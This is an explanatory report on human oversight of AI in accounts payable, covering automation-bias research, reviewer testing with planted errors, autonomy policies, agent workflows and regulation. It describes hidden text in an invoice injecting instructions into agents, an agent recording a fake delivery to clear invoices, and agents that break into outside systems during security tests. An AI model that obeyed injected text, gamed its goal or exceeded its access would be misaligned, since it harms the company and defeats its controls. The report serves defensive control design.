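In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte Australia, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report assessed the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book and named one of his colleagues as the author. He found other invented references, and the report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

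Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version released in October removed the invented material and disclosed the use of a generative AI model from OpenAI. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

Anyone who looked up the sources could easily find these errors, but they were almost impossible to spot by reading the report alone, because an invented reference has the same form as a real one. Rudge knew his colleague's work and could see that the title didn't fit her field, but other reviewers would have had to search for the book.

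Hom (2026), a vice president at the insurer MetLife who writes for internal auditors, describes her own checks in *AI Output*. She opens every source that an AI gives her and recalculates any number that goes into a decision or a report, and she recommends that others do the same. She also asks the AI what it is unsure about, but this is a weaker check because models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their errors.

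### When the AI answers first

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own checking should have led them to reject it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that doctors use to decide on next steps. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong.

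| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the invoice company's clerks caught only 19.8% of the errors in their queue, about 111 wrong invoices a month would reach the ledger. That comes to $1.33 million a year, above the company's allowance. If they caught 45.5%, the total would be about $1.04 million.

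But these percentages do not apply directly to accounting, or even to ordinary radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and that the radiologists believed it was a newly developed product. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, compared with 3.2% of the invoices in the clerks' queue. Choosing a mammogram category also requires judgement, whereas a clerk can check a total against an invoice and get a definite answer. The results are therefore more relevant to account codes and estimates than to amounts.

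Experience helped in this experiment, and it helped even more in a smaller one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that experts can resist false alarms, and it doesn't show whether they would notice an aneurysm the AI missed.

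A 2025 trial comes closer to how people use generative AI at work. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's original advice, and the other got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

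Three doctors graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The averages cover all six cases, but the second group's advice was flawed in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

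This suggests that a training course isn't enough to protect reviewers. An accountant reviewing an AI's memo on a lease has a similar task, because she must judge a fluent argument and may have no single figure to check it against. Still, the trial was small, the preprint measured diagnosis rather than accounting work, and the model is now old. A newer model would make fewer errors, but they might be just as persuasive.

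### Whether review makes the result more accurate

A reviewer can also do harm by changing a correct answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked at the net effect by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

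The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers tested both situations with the same interface. At identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people using the AI 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

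In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in a review queue. The results are therefore relevant to the invoice company, but they varied widely between experiments, and few of the tasks resembled accounting. The experiments also measured average performance, in which a $40 mistake may count as much as a $400,000 one, so a clerk who stops the occasional huge error can still be worth paying even if the average doesn't change.

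For the invoice company, the condition is simple. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The routing calculations assume that reviewers catch 70% of errors and spoil one correct invoice in 500. At those rates, review corrects more errors than it introduces only if the AI gets more than about 0.28% of invoices wrong. The 7,000 invoices that the company posts automatically have an error rate of 0.5%, so reviewing them would reduce errors now but increase them if the model improved much further.

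None of these experiments had accountants review transactions that an AI had coded. The closest measurement in finance is the 44–61% catch rate from He and colleagues, which shows how well people find errors but not whether an AI's answer would have misled them. Practitioners worry about this. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University who co-wrote COSO's guidance, told Accounting Today that with routine tasks "we just click and click and click and click and don't think".

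### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also took much less time to decide that an image contained none.

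Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, so half the scans showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier.

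The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and the radiologists also knew that the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, since no patient's treatment depended on it. That is plausible, though people may concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them.

Reviewers may also be more likely to miss kinds of error that are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who corrects several wrong account codes a day may thus become good at finding them but still overlook a changed bank account number, an error that comes up once a year.

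*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. If clerks' misses are similar, the company could correct some of them by holding approved invoices until the end of the day and letting clerks reverse their decisions.

Invoice review differs from these tasks because the clerk usually knows where to look and doesn't have to search a noisy image to compare two totals. The results probably apply better to reading a 60-page contract to see whether the AI left out a clause. But a clerk who finds 50 matching totals in a row may well look less carefully at the next one, so she could still miss an error.

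Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors when the model is better. At a 70% catch rate, reviewing all 10,000 invoices costs $60,000 a month and finds 91 of the 130 errors, or about $660 for each error found. The other 39 reach the ledger. Now suppose a new model makes only 50 errors, and the clerks' catch rate falls to 50%. They find 25 and miss 25, at a cost of $2,400 for each error found. The company should still take the new model, because fewer errors reach the ledger. The catch rate would have to fall to about 20% before the ledger became less accurate than it was with the old model. But a manager who still assumes a 70% catch rate would expect only 15 errors to get through, 10 fewer than actually do.

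Reviewers tend to miss errors that are rare. Sending only risky invoices to clerks helps because errors are more common among them. About 3.2% of the 3,000 invoices in the queue are wrong, compared with 1.3% of all invoices. The problem remains, though, because 3.2% is still low. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

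### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on evidence about how people perform this role, he argues that they are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He adds that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because human oversight makes them seem safer. When something goes wrong, the person overseeing the algorithm can be blamed instead of whoever chose it.

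A company could use review in the same way. If its AI got 10% of invoices wrong, the project's sponsor might point out that a clerk approves every posting. The control would look complete on paper, and the clerk would take the blame for any errors she missed.

The experiments support Green's premise that people often fail at oversight, but they don't show that people always fail. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study found 70% of the cancers under ordinary working conditions, which is useful. The best reply to Green is that a company can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch and refuse to rely on a review that does badly. This is close to Green's own proposal to require agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt it.

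His objection still partly holds even then, because a good catch rate doesn't prove that the AI was suitable for the task, or that the company was right to rely on review instead of fixing the errors at their source. The company should therefore set a maximum error rate for the AI before review as well as a minimum catch rate for the reviewers. Otherwise, the reviewers could catch so many errors that no one notices the model getting worse.

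### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The mammogram study also shows how such a test can work. Each planted scan had a fictitious name and number and went through the normal queue, but the hospital blocked it from becoming an official result. Radiologists learned that a scan was a test only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. None reported recognising a planted case. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely as a quality audit.

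Airports already test their screeners in a similar way. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe a system, required in many countries, in which software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. A screener who spots one immediately learns that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

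For its own test, the invoice company could take 50 errors it has already corrected, including misread totals, wrong accounts and missing pages, and recreate them on invoices from real suppliers. It would add these invoices to the queue over three months, with the confidence scores that such errors usually receive. The clerks review about 9,000 invoices in that time, so the share of wrong ones would rise only from 3.2% to 3.7%. The software must block the planted invoices from posting and payment, whatever the clerk decides. A rejection should count as a catch only if the clerk identifies the planted error, because she might reject the invoice for another reason.

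Suppose the clerks catch 35 of the 50, which is 70%. The true catch rate could be higher or lower, and a standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With a measured rate p of 0.7, n = 50, and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 56% to 81%.

If reviewers catch 56% of the errors in the invoices they check, about 77 wrong invoices a month would reach the ledger, including those that nobody reviews, and misstate it by roughly $920,000 a year. If they catch 81%, the figures would be 53 invoices and $640,000. Both misstatements are below the $1.2 million allowance, so a test of this size is precise enough for the company's decision, provided the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. If the test used 200 planted errors and reviewers caught 140, the interval would narrow to about 63–76%.

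Fifty errors are too few to compare types of error. If ten of them are wrong account codes and the clerks catch seven, the interval for account codes runs from about 40% to 89%. Fifty errors are also too few to compare individual clerks. The 14 radiologists saw about eight test cases each, and the researchers treated the whole practice as a single reader. The company should likewise use the result to judge its review process, not to rank its three clerks.

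The company should also plant correct invoices. If it tests only with errors, a clerk who rejects everything gets a perfect score. In the mammogram study, the radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases during normal work. Measuring how often clerks wrongly change a correct invoice takes many more cases, because at a rate of one in 500, they would make only one such mistake on average in 500 correct invoices.

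### Ways to improve the catch rate

The surest way to keep an AI's answer from influencing a reviewer is to hide it until she has given her own. The clerk would enter the amount and account from the documents, and the software would then compare her entries with the AI's. If she gets 95% of invoices right on her own, and is no less accurate on the ones the AI gets wrong, she will disagree with the AI on at least 90 of the 95 errors in the queue. She will also disagree on about 145 invoices where the AI was right, so a second person will have to settle about 235 disagreements a month.

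This calculation is idealised because invoices that confuse the AI will often confuse the clerk too. The FRC recommends an independent view for some or all of an output but gives no measurements. Because the method takes more time than ordinary review, the company might use it only for invoices above $20,000 and for its random sample. It is especially useful for the sample, because if clerks see the AI's answer first and accept some of its mistakes, the sample will overstate the system's accuracy.

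Forcing reviewers to check the source is cheaper. The software could keep the "approve" button inactive until the clerk has opened the invoice. But she could open it without reading it, and similar measures have had poor results in laboratory searches. Becker and colleagues report that showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not make their search more thorough or reduce misses of rare targets. Making them wait before answering did not eliminate the misses. It is probably better to have the clerk type the total from the invoice image, or highlight the line that supports the account code, because she can't do either without finding the evidence.

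The evidence for warnings on doubtful items is better, but mixed. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

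Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists both among the safeguards that Dratsch proposed, but his experiment didn't test them. The ratings in the 2026 trial may have worked better because they came from other models and pointed to specific cases, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of the benchmark figure. The company should also expect some false reassurance, since models often share errors and a green light on a wrong invoice may make the clerk less likely to check it.

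Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 test displays with feedback helped them find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the test displays contained the matching kind. The researchers concluded that the tests worked because they made targets seem more common, not because of the feedback alone. So planting misread totals will probably not help clerks find duplicate invoices.

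*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each scan.

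Having two clerks review each invoice would double the cost. If each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 91%. Their misses are unlikely to be independent if both see the same wrong answer from the AI, or if each assumes the other will be careful. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading of rare targets as inconclusive, so the company should test a pair of clerks with planted errors before relying on the 91% figure.

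Rotation means moving clerks between review and other work, or between groups of suppliers. It might interrupt the habit of clicking through a queue, and it makes collusion between a clerk and a supplier harder. But a clerk who moves to new suppliers loses the knowledge that lets her notice an odd bill. None of the experiments above tested rotation. The company could compare catch rates on planted errors before and after rotation begins, but it would need about 290 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%.

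## Written criteria for letting a model act without review

Clerks review about 3,000 of the hypothetical company's 10,000 monthly invoices. The AI posts the other 7,000 before anyone reviews them, an authority that a company would normally give an employee in writing, with a spending limit. If the AI's authority exists only as a software setting, an auditor can see that the confidence threshold is 95%, but not who chose it, what evidence supported it, or what would make the company revoke this authority.

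COSO's guidance names many parts of a policy but doesn't include a sample policy. For automated posting, Emett and colleagues list a posting policy, a register of thresholds and a matrix of duties that one person must not combine. They want every AI system to have a named owner who can change it and answers for the results, and they want its objectives to state which uses are allowed and which are unacceptable. Their list for posting omits three things a company needs before it lets a model write to the ledger: a value limit, an expiry date and a check on whether the company can undo a mistake.

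### A draft for the invoice company

| Item | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted task | Extract, code, match and post supplier invoices. The system may not pay invoices, add suppliers or change bank details. |
| Permitted data | Digital invoices in US dollars from approved suppliers, with a purchase order and a record of goods received |
| Value limits | $17,000 per invoice, and per purchase order over 30 days; $400,000 a day in total |
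| Validated error rate | Below 1% of unreviewed invoices at 95% confidence, shown by at most 12 errors in a random 1,950 |
| Confidence threshold | 95%, for the model version, prompt and settings on file |
| Always to a person | New suppliers, new templates, scans, credit notes, changed bank details, possible duplicates, equipment above $5,000 |
| Reversibility | No payment until five working days after posting |
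| Owner | The accounts payable manager, by name |
| Approvers | The financial controller and the head of internal control, neither of whom can configure the system |
| Expiry | 12 months after approval, or on any change of model |
| Withdrawal | Five errors in the monthly random sample of 300, any posting outside the limits, or a vendor update that nobody tested |

The 1% error limit comes from the company's allowance of about 100 wrong invoices a month. At a 70% catch rate, clerks miss about 29 of the errors in their queue, which allows about 71 errors among the 7,000 unreviewed invoices, or 1%. The limit therefore depends on the clerks' catch rate. If they catch only 56%, the low end of the range from the planted-error test, they miss 42, and the limit falls to about 0.8%.

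The permission stops before payment because an accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry in minutes, but money sent to a fraudster's account may never come back. The five-day gap gives clerks time to check the random sample while the company still has the cash. Even a ledger entry gets harder to undo once the company has closed the month or published its results, so the company might lower the value limits in the last few days of each quarter.

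The permission should have an expiry date, because otherwise it continues by default even when it is based on last year's suppliers. Emett and colleagues recommend expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts in monitoring systems, and the same reasoning applies here. The owner should start the renewal a couple of months before the permission expires, because the clerks cannot handle 7,000 extra invoices on the day it lapses.

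### COSO's auto-posting example, clause by clause

COSO's reconciliation agent posts a match only if its confidence exceeds "a validated threshold", but the example doesn't define "validated". For the invoice company, it should mean that somebody tested the 95% threshold on invoices that weren't used to choose it, and measured the error rate among those scoring above it. The score in the example also covers only the match, and an invoice can match its purchase order but still be coded to the wrong account. The company should apply its threshold to the lowest of the scores for extraction, coding and matching.

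To act without review, the agent must also find no policy exception, however high its score. Deleting a rule from the list of exceptions has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, yet the example requires approval only for changes to the threshold. Elsewhere in the guidance, Emett and colleagues ask companies to lock configurations and to document approval of changes to prompts and data sources. The same controls should apply to the list of exceptions.

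Everything else goes to a queue with the context a person needs to review it, including the reason the system stopped it. If a clerk doesn't know that an invoice is in her queue because of a new bank account number, she may check the total, find it correct and approve the invoice without checking the account. When she overrides the system, Emett and colleagues want her reason attached to the transaction record.

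Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the evidence must be logged. The log should contain the old and new values, the reason, the test results and the approvers' names. A second signature adds little assurance if that person signs because the first did, or if both report to the manager whose backlog the change would clear.

After a change, the company samples the postings to check their accuracy and monitors the model for changes in behaviour. Sampling finds errors only after they reach the ledger. The company can do some of this checking beforehand by applying the proposed threshold to last month's reviewed invoices and counting the errors it would have let through.

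### How a threshold loosens

Suppose the invoice company lowers its threshold four times in a year, and each time the AI posts another 500 invoices a month without review. Based on the earlier figures, each additional 500 invoices contain about nine errors, of which clerks would have caught six or seven. No single step looks alarming, but after the fourth, 89 wrong invoices reach the ledger each month instead of 64, and the expected annual misstatement has risen from about $760,000 to $1.07 million. Two more steps would end review and raise the misstatement to $1.56 million, above materiality.

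An ordinary random sample would probably miss this. A sample of 300 from the original 7,000 invoices contains 1.5 errors on average, and a sample of 300 from the 7,500 after the first step contains about 1.8. Sampling the invoices that the change affects is much more informative. The 500 newly released invoices have an error rate of about 1.85%, almost four times that of the original 7,000, and reviewing all of them for one month costs $3,000. COSO's example doesn't specify the sample size or which items the sample should come from.

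Each request to change a threshold should also show how far the threshold has moved in total since the last full validation. Otherwise, the approvers see only a small step from last month's value. A register that lists every threshold, with its date and evidence, makes that comparison easy.

A threshold can also become less strict in practice without anyone changing it. If a vendor's update raises the model's confidence score for every invoice by two points, more invoices will clear 95%. Emett and colleagues suggest watching for shifts in the distribution of confidence scores. The invoice company could require an investigation if the share of invoices posted automatically rises from 70% to 75% with no approved change.

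The person who tunes the system must not approve its output. An employee who could do both might exempt a friend's company from the duplicate check and then approve whatever still reached the queue. In a company with only one accountant, the owner or an outside accountant could approve changes to the system's settings and read the log each month.

### Review before use, or intervention on exceptions

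Crowe's three tiers help to decide which processes are candidates for letting a model act without review, but they are too coarse for routing individual invoices. Elggren and colleagues rank AI uses by their effect on the financial statements, the judgement involved, the level of automation and the reliability of the data. Each tier keeps the controls of the one below it and adds more.

| Tier | Examples | What people do | Suggested controls |
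|---|---|---|---|
| 1: high risk | Manual journal entries, fair value estimates, forecasts | Approve output before use | Tier 2 controls, plus real-time review |
| 2: moderate risk | Accruals for unpaid bills, reconciliations, account analysis | Monitor, and intervene on exceptions | Tier 3 controls, plus sampling, monitoring of exception rates and periodic reassessment |
| 3: low risk | Data extraction, help with matching and classification | Set the limits and periodically review output for exceptions | Change management, logging, approval and drift analysis |

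The invoice process is hard to place in a tier. Extraction is in the lowest tier because it is easy to verify and its effects are contained. But when extraction feeds automatic posting, an error goes straight to the ledger. The company should rank the process as a whole, which probably puts it in tier 2. Sampling is one of the suggested controls for that tier, and the company needs it because a periodic review of exceptions won't find errors the system never flagged.

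Using the level of automation to set the tier is also slightly circular, because the tier determines how much of the work people do. Removing the reviewer from a process makes it more automated, which could push it into a tier that requires one. It is simpler to rank the task first, by the money involved and the judgement required, and then decide how much to automate.

Two models of oversight underlie the tiers. In the first, a person reviews and approves the output before anyone uses it. That review is the main control and the AI only assists, so the audit evidence is the reviewer's sign-off, re-performance of the work or documented corroboration. In the second, which Crowe calls "human-led agents", the system acts and people step in when it crosses a threshold or raises an exception. The automated process is then part of the control and may need IT general controls. The audit evidence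 is exception logs, tuning history, records of who governs the thresholds, and proof that people resolved alerts in time.

A company that removes the reviewer therefore needs a different kind of evidence, because old sign-offs will not support the new arrangement. Elggren and colleagues would allow this change only for selected uses with well-understood performance and effective monitoring. They report that review before use is still standard where outputs could affect estimates, disclosures or other high-risk areas. They say human-led agents are not yet widely used near financial processes because it is harder to establish who owns and governs them.

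### From parallel running to wider autonomy

The invoice company can reach its 7,000 unreviewed invoices in stages. The figures below are one possible plan.

| Stage | What the AI may do | Evidence needed to move on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Process every invoice, but post nothing | At most 12 errors in 1,950 invoices above the threshold, including a quarter-end | Clerks' own entries are already the ledger |
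| Approval of each entry | Draft entries that clerks approve | Clerks catch about 70% of planted errors; limits and stop mechanism pass their tests | Clerks enter invoices by hand |
| Limited autonomy | Post 2,000 invoices a month, each under $1,000, from regular suppliers | At most 12 errors in 1,950 over three months, and the same result for the invoices to be added | Every invoice returns to clerks |
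| Wider autonomy | Post up to 7,000 a month within the full policy | Monthly samples and yearly renewal | Return to limited autonomy or the previous model version |

During parallel running, the clerks should not see the AI's answers. The FRC points out that early versions of a tool carry more risk partly because the training, guidance and prompt library may be unfinished. A pilot therefore tests the staff's preparation as well as the model.

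A good record at the limited stage is weak evidence for the next stage, because the company starts with its easiest invoices. Suppose the first 2,000 contain only four of the 35 errors expected in all 7,000. The remaining 5,000 then have an error rate of 0.62%, about three times as high. Clerks are still processing those invoices, so the company can compare its second sample with the clerks' work before it lets the model handle them. Emett and colleagues describe a legal department that does something similar on a small scale. It runs side-by-side tests on each new type of contract clause before its extraction tool may handle that type.

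Returning to full human review is often the weakest part of such a plan. Reviewing 3,000 invoices a month takes about three clerks, but reviewing all 10,000 takes about 1,500 hours, or ten clerks. If the company has let the other seven go, it can withdraw the AI's permission but won't have enough clerks to do the work. It could keep the previous model version ready, arrange temporary staff in advance, and have the remaining clerks start with the largest invoices. Reviewing the 100 invoices above $20,000 takes only 15 hours and covers 40% of the month's spending. The clerks also need to process some invoices from scratch in normal months so that they remember how.

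Restoring a model's permission to act without review should require more than a repaired prompt. In a COSO example on expense monitoring, poor results trigger retraining, and people then test the new version side by side with the old one. The control owner and the reviewers both sign off before the new version goes live. The invoice company could follow the same procedure and restart at the limited stage.

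### Agents that take several steps

The AI systems discussed so far follow a fixed sequence that ends in a posting. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) covers systems with more freedom. An agent performs one defined task using memory and software tools. In an agentic workflow, an orchestrating agent breaks up a larger goal and delegates the parts. For instance, one agent might match invoices, a second research discrepancies and a third write to suppliers, before a person gives final approval.

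Suppose a supplier bills 120 units against an order for 100. The research agent finds an email about "the extra 20", which concerns another order, and marks the difference as explained. The matching agent accepts the explanation, and the third agent confirms the amount to the supplier. The final approver sees a resolved exception with a plausible note. KPMG warns that errors can cascade in this way because an agent's task may not include checking another agent's work, and the agent may even rationalise a wrong result it receives.

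A workflow can also remove the segregation of duties. In most companies, one employee sets up a supplier, another approves its invoices and a third releases the payments, so fraud usually takes at least two of them. A single workflow might do all three jobs. Dividing the jobs among three agents restores less independence than it seems to if they all use the same model, because one flaw can affect all three. For example, hidden text in an invoice that tells the reader to treat the supplier's new bank account as verified might deceive all three agents, though it would be unlikely to deceive three employees.

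KPMG's other concerns are more ordinary:

- **Shared accounts:** if several agents log in under one service account, the audit trail shows that "finance-service" changed a bank account number but not which agent did it, or on whose instructions.
- **Misaligned goals:** an agent told to clear unmatched invoices might record a delivery that never happened, because that clears the invoice.
- **Ungoverned agents:** if any employee can build an agent, the company may not know how many it has or who is responsible for them.

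KPMG presents these as potential risks and gives no cases or frequencies. Most of the remedies are familiar from managing employees. Each agent gets its own identity, a named owner and an entry in a central inventory, and an agent that isn't in the inventory gets no access to the ledger.

The FRC's guidance for audit firms shows what a policy for agents has to add. Its "scope and authority boundary rules" define which actions a system may take, which tools it may use, when it may repeat a step and when it needs a person's authorisation. Separate rules cover failures, including when to escalate and how to fail safely. People can intervene at control points, for example when an intermediate result is ready, when the system is about to take a certain action, or after a set amount of time or activity. In the billing example, a control point before any message to a supplier would have given someone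 a chance to read the email about the extra 20 units.

The company must also decide whether an agent may choose its own sequence of steps. The FRC says that more autonomy often makes a system more flexible but may add risk, and that designers can fix the steps in advance if the task is always the same. Invoice processing rarely varies, so the company would gain little from letting an agent plan it. Letting an agent choose its steps makes more sense for researching an unusual discrepancy, provided the agent can only read records and propose an answer.

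### Limits outside the model

An AI agent may not always follow a rule in its prompt, such as "never post an invoice above $17,000", because the prompt is only one of the inputs that shape the model's output. The FRC notes that in a long task, the system may repeatedly compress its instructions to fit the model's limited working space, which can change their meaning. Malicious text in a document can also lead the model to disregard the instructions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the systems of real outside organisations during security tests.

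The limit should therefore be in the accounting system, which can reject a posting above $17,000 whatever the model produces. KPMG recommends treating agents as privileged users with the least access they need. The invoice agent's account would have permission to read invoices, orders and delivery records and to post entries within its limits, but not to record deliveries, change suppliers' details, release payments or edit its own thresholds. These restrictions also restore some segregation of duties, because the agent can't take over another role even if its instructions go wrong.

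Because the AI can misread a large invoice as a small one, the accounting system should also apply the limit to the amount on the purchase order. But a limit on single invoices doesn't restrict the total. The AI posts about 330 unreviewed invoices on a normal working day, worth roughly $200,000. If a fault misplaced decimal points, the same number of postings could total $5.6 million without any of them exceeding the $17,000 limit. The draft policy's daily cap of $400,000 stops further postings until a person has looked at them.

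A stop mechanism also has to work when the model doesn't follow instructions, so disabling the agent's account is more reliable than messaging it to stop. Any clerk should be able to disable the account, but restarting the agent should require both approvers, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a fault that runs overnight. The company should rehearse a stop before it grants any autonomy, partly to find out what happens to half-finished work. If the agent has posted an invoice but not yet marked it as processed, a careless restart could post it twice.

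### Legal limits on unreviewed decisions

Accounting rules leave a company fairly free to decide what a model may do alone, but European law restricts automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* dates these restrictions to May 2018.

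Posting a company's bill for office chairs is not a decision of this kind, but refusing credit to a sole trader could be, and so could automatically finding an employee's expense claim fraudulent. The invoice company should exclude such cases from its posting policy and send them to someone with the authority to overrule the model.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban in Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the proposed changes. EDRi, a digital rights network, opposed the changes, and the text was only a draft, so a company should plan for the existing ban and check whether the law has changed before it deploys a system.

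The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, moving from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision may still fall under the rules if a clerk clicks "approve" without opening the file. The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), covers how to tell whether a decision falls under the rules and which safeguards apply.

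Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises this as meaning that the people in charge should understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to disregard or override its output and stop the system. These duties concern whether people can intervene effectively, which is different from approving every output in advance.

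*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates for these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The National Law Review's list does not include ordinary invoice posting, but a company that reuses the same model to assess customers' credit or screen job applicants would need to check those rules.

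## Tracking performance and changes over time

Suppose the invoice company tests its AI in January, finds 10 errors in 1,950 invoices and lets it post 7,000 invoices a month without review. In October the vendor replaces the model, and the error rate among those invoices rises from 0.5% to 5%. From October through December, about 1,050 wrong invoices reach the ledger, worth roughly $1.05 million. The January test result is correct only for January, so an auditor needs evidence from the other eleven months to conclude that the control worked all year.

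IT general controls provide less of that evidence for a vendor's model than for a conventional program, because the vendor may change the model without the company knowing. Accuracy can also fall when suppliers change their invoices. Elggren and colleagues therefore want management to track trends in accuracy, completeness and exceptions and, in the early months, to compare output with expected results almost immediately.

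### How much behaviour changes between versions

Newer models are usually better on average, but they may do a particular job worse with an existing prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. The models rated how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. With one prompt, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact matches from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another, which splits the judgement into several questions, the same switch raised them from 39.0% to 45.1%. Switching from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash changed the figure by less than two percentage points with either prompt.

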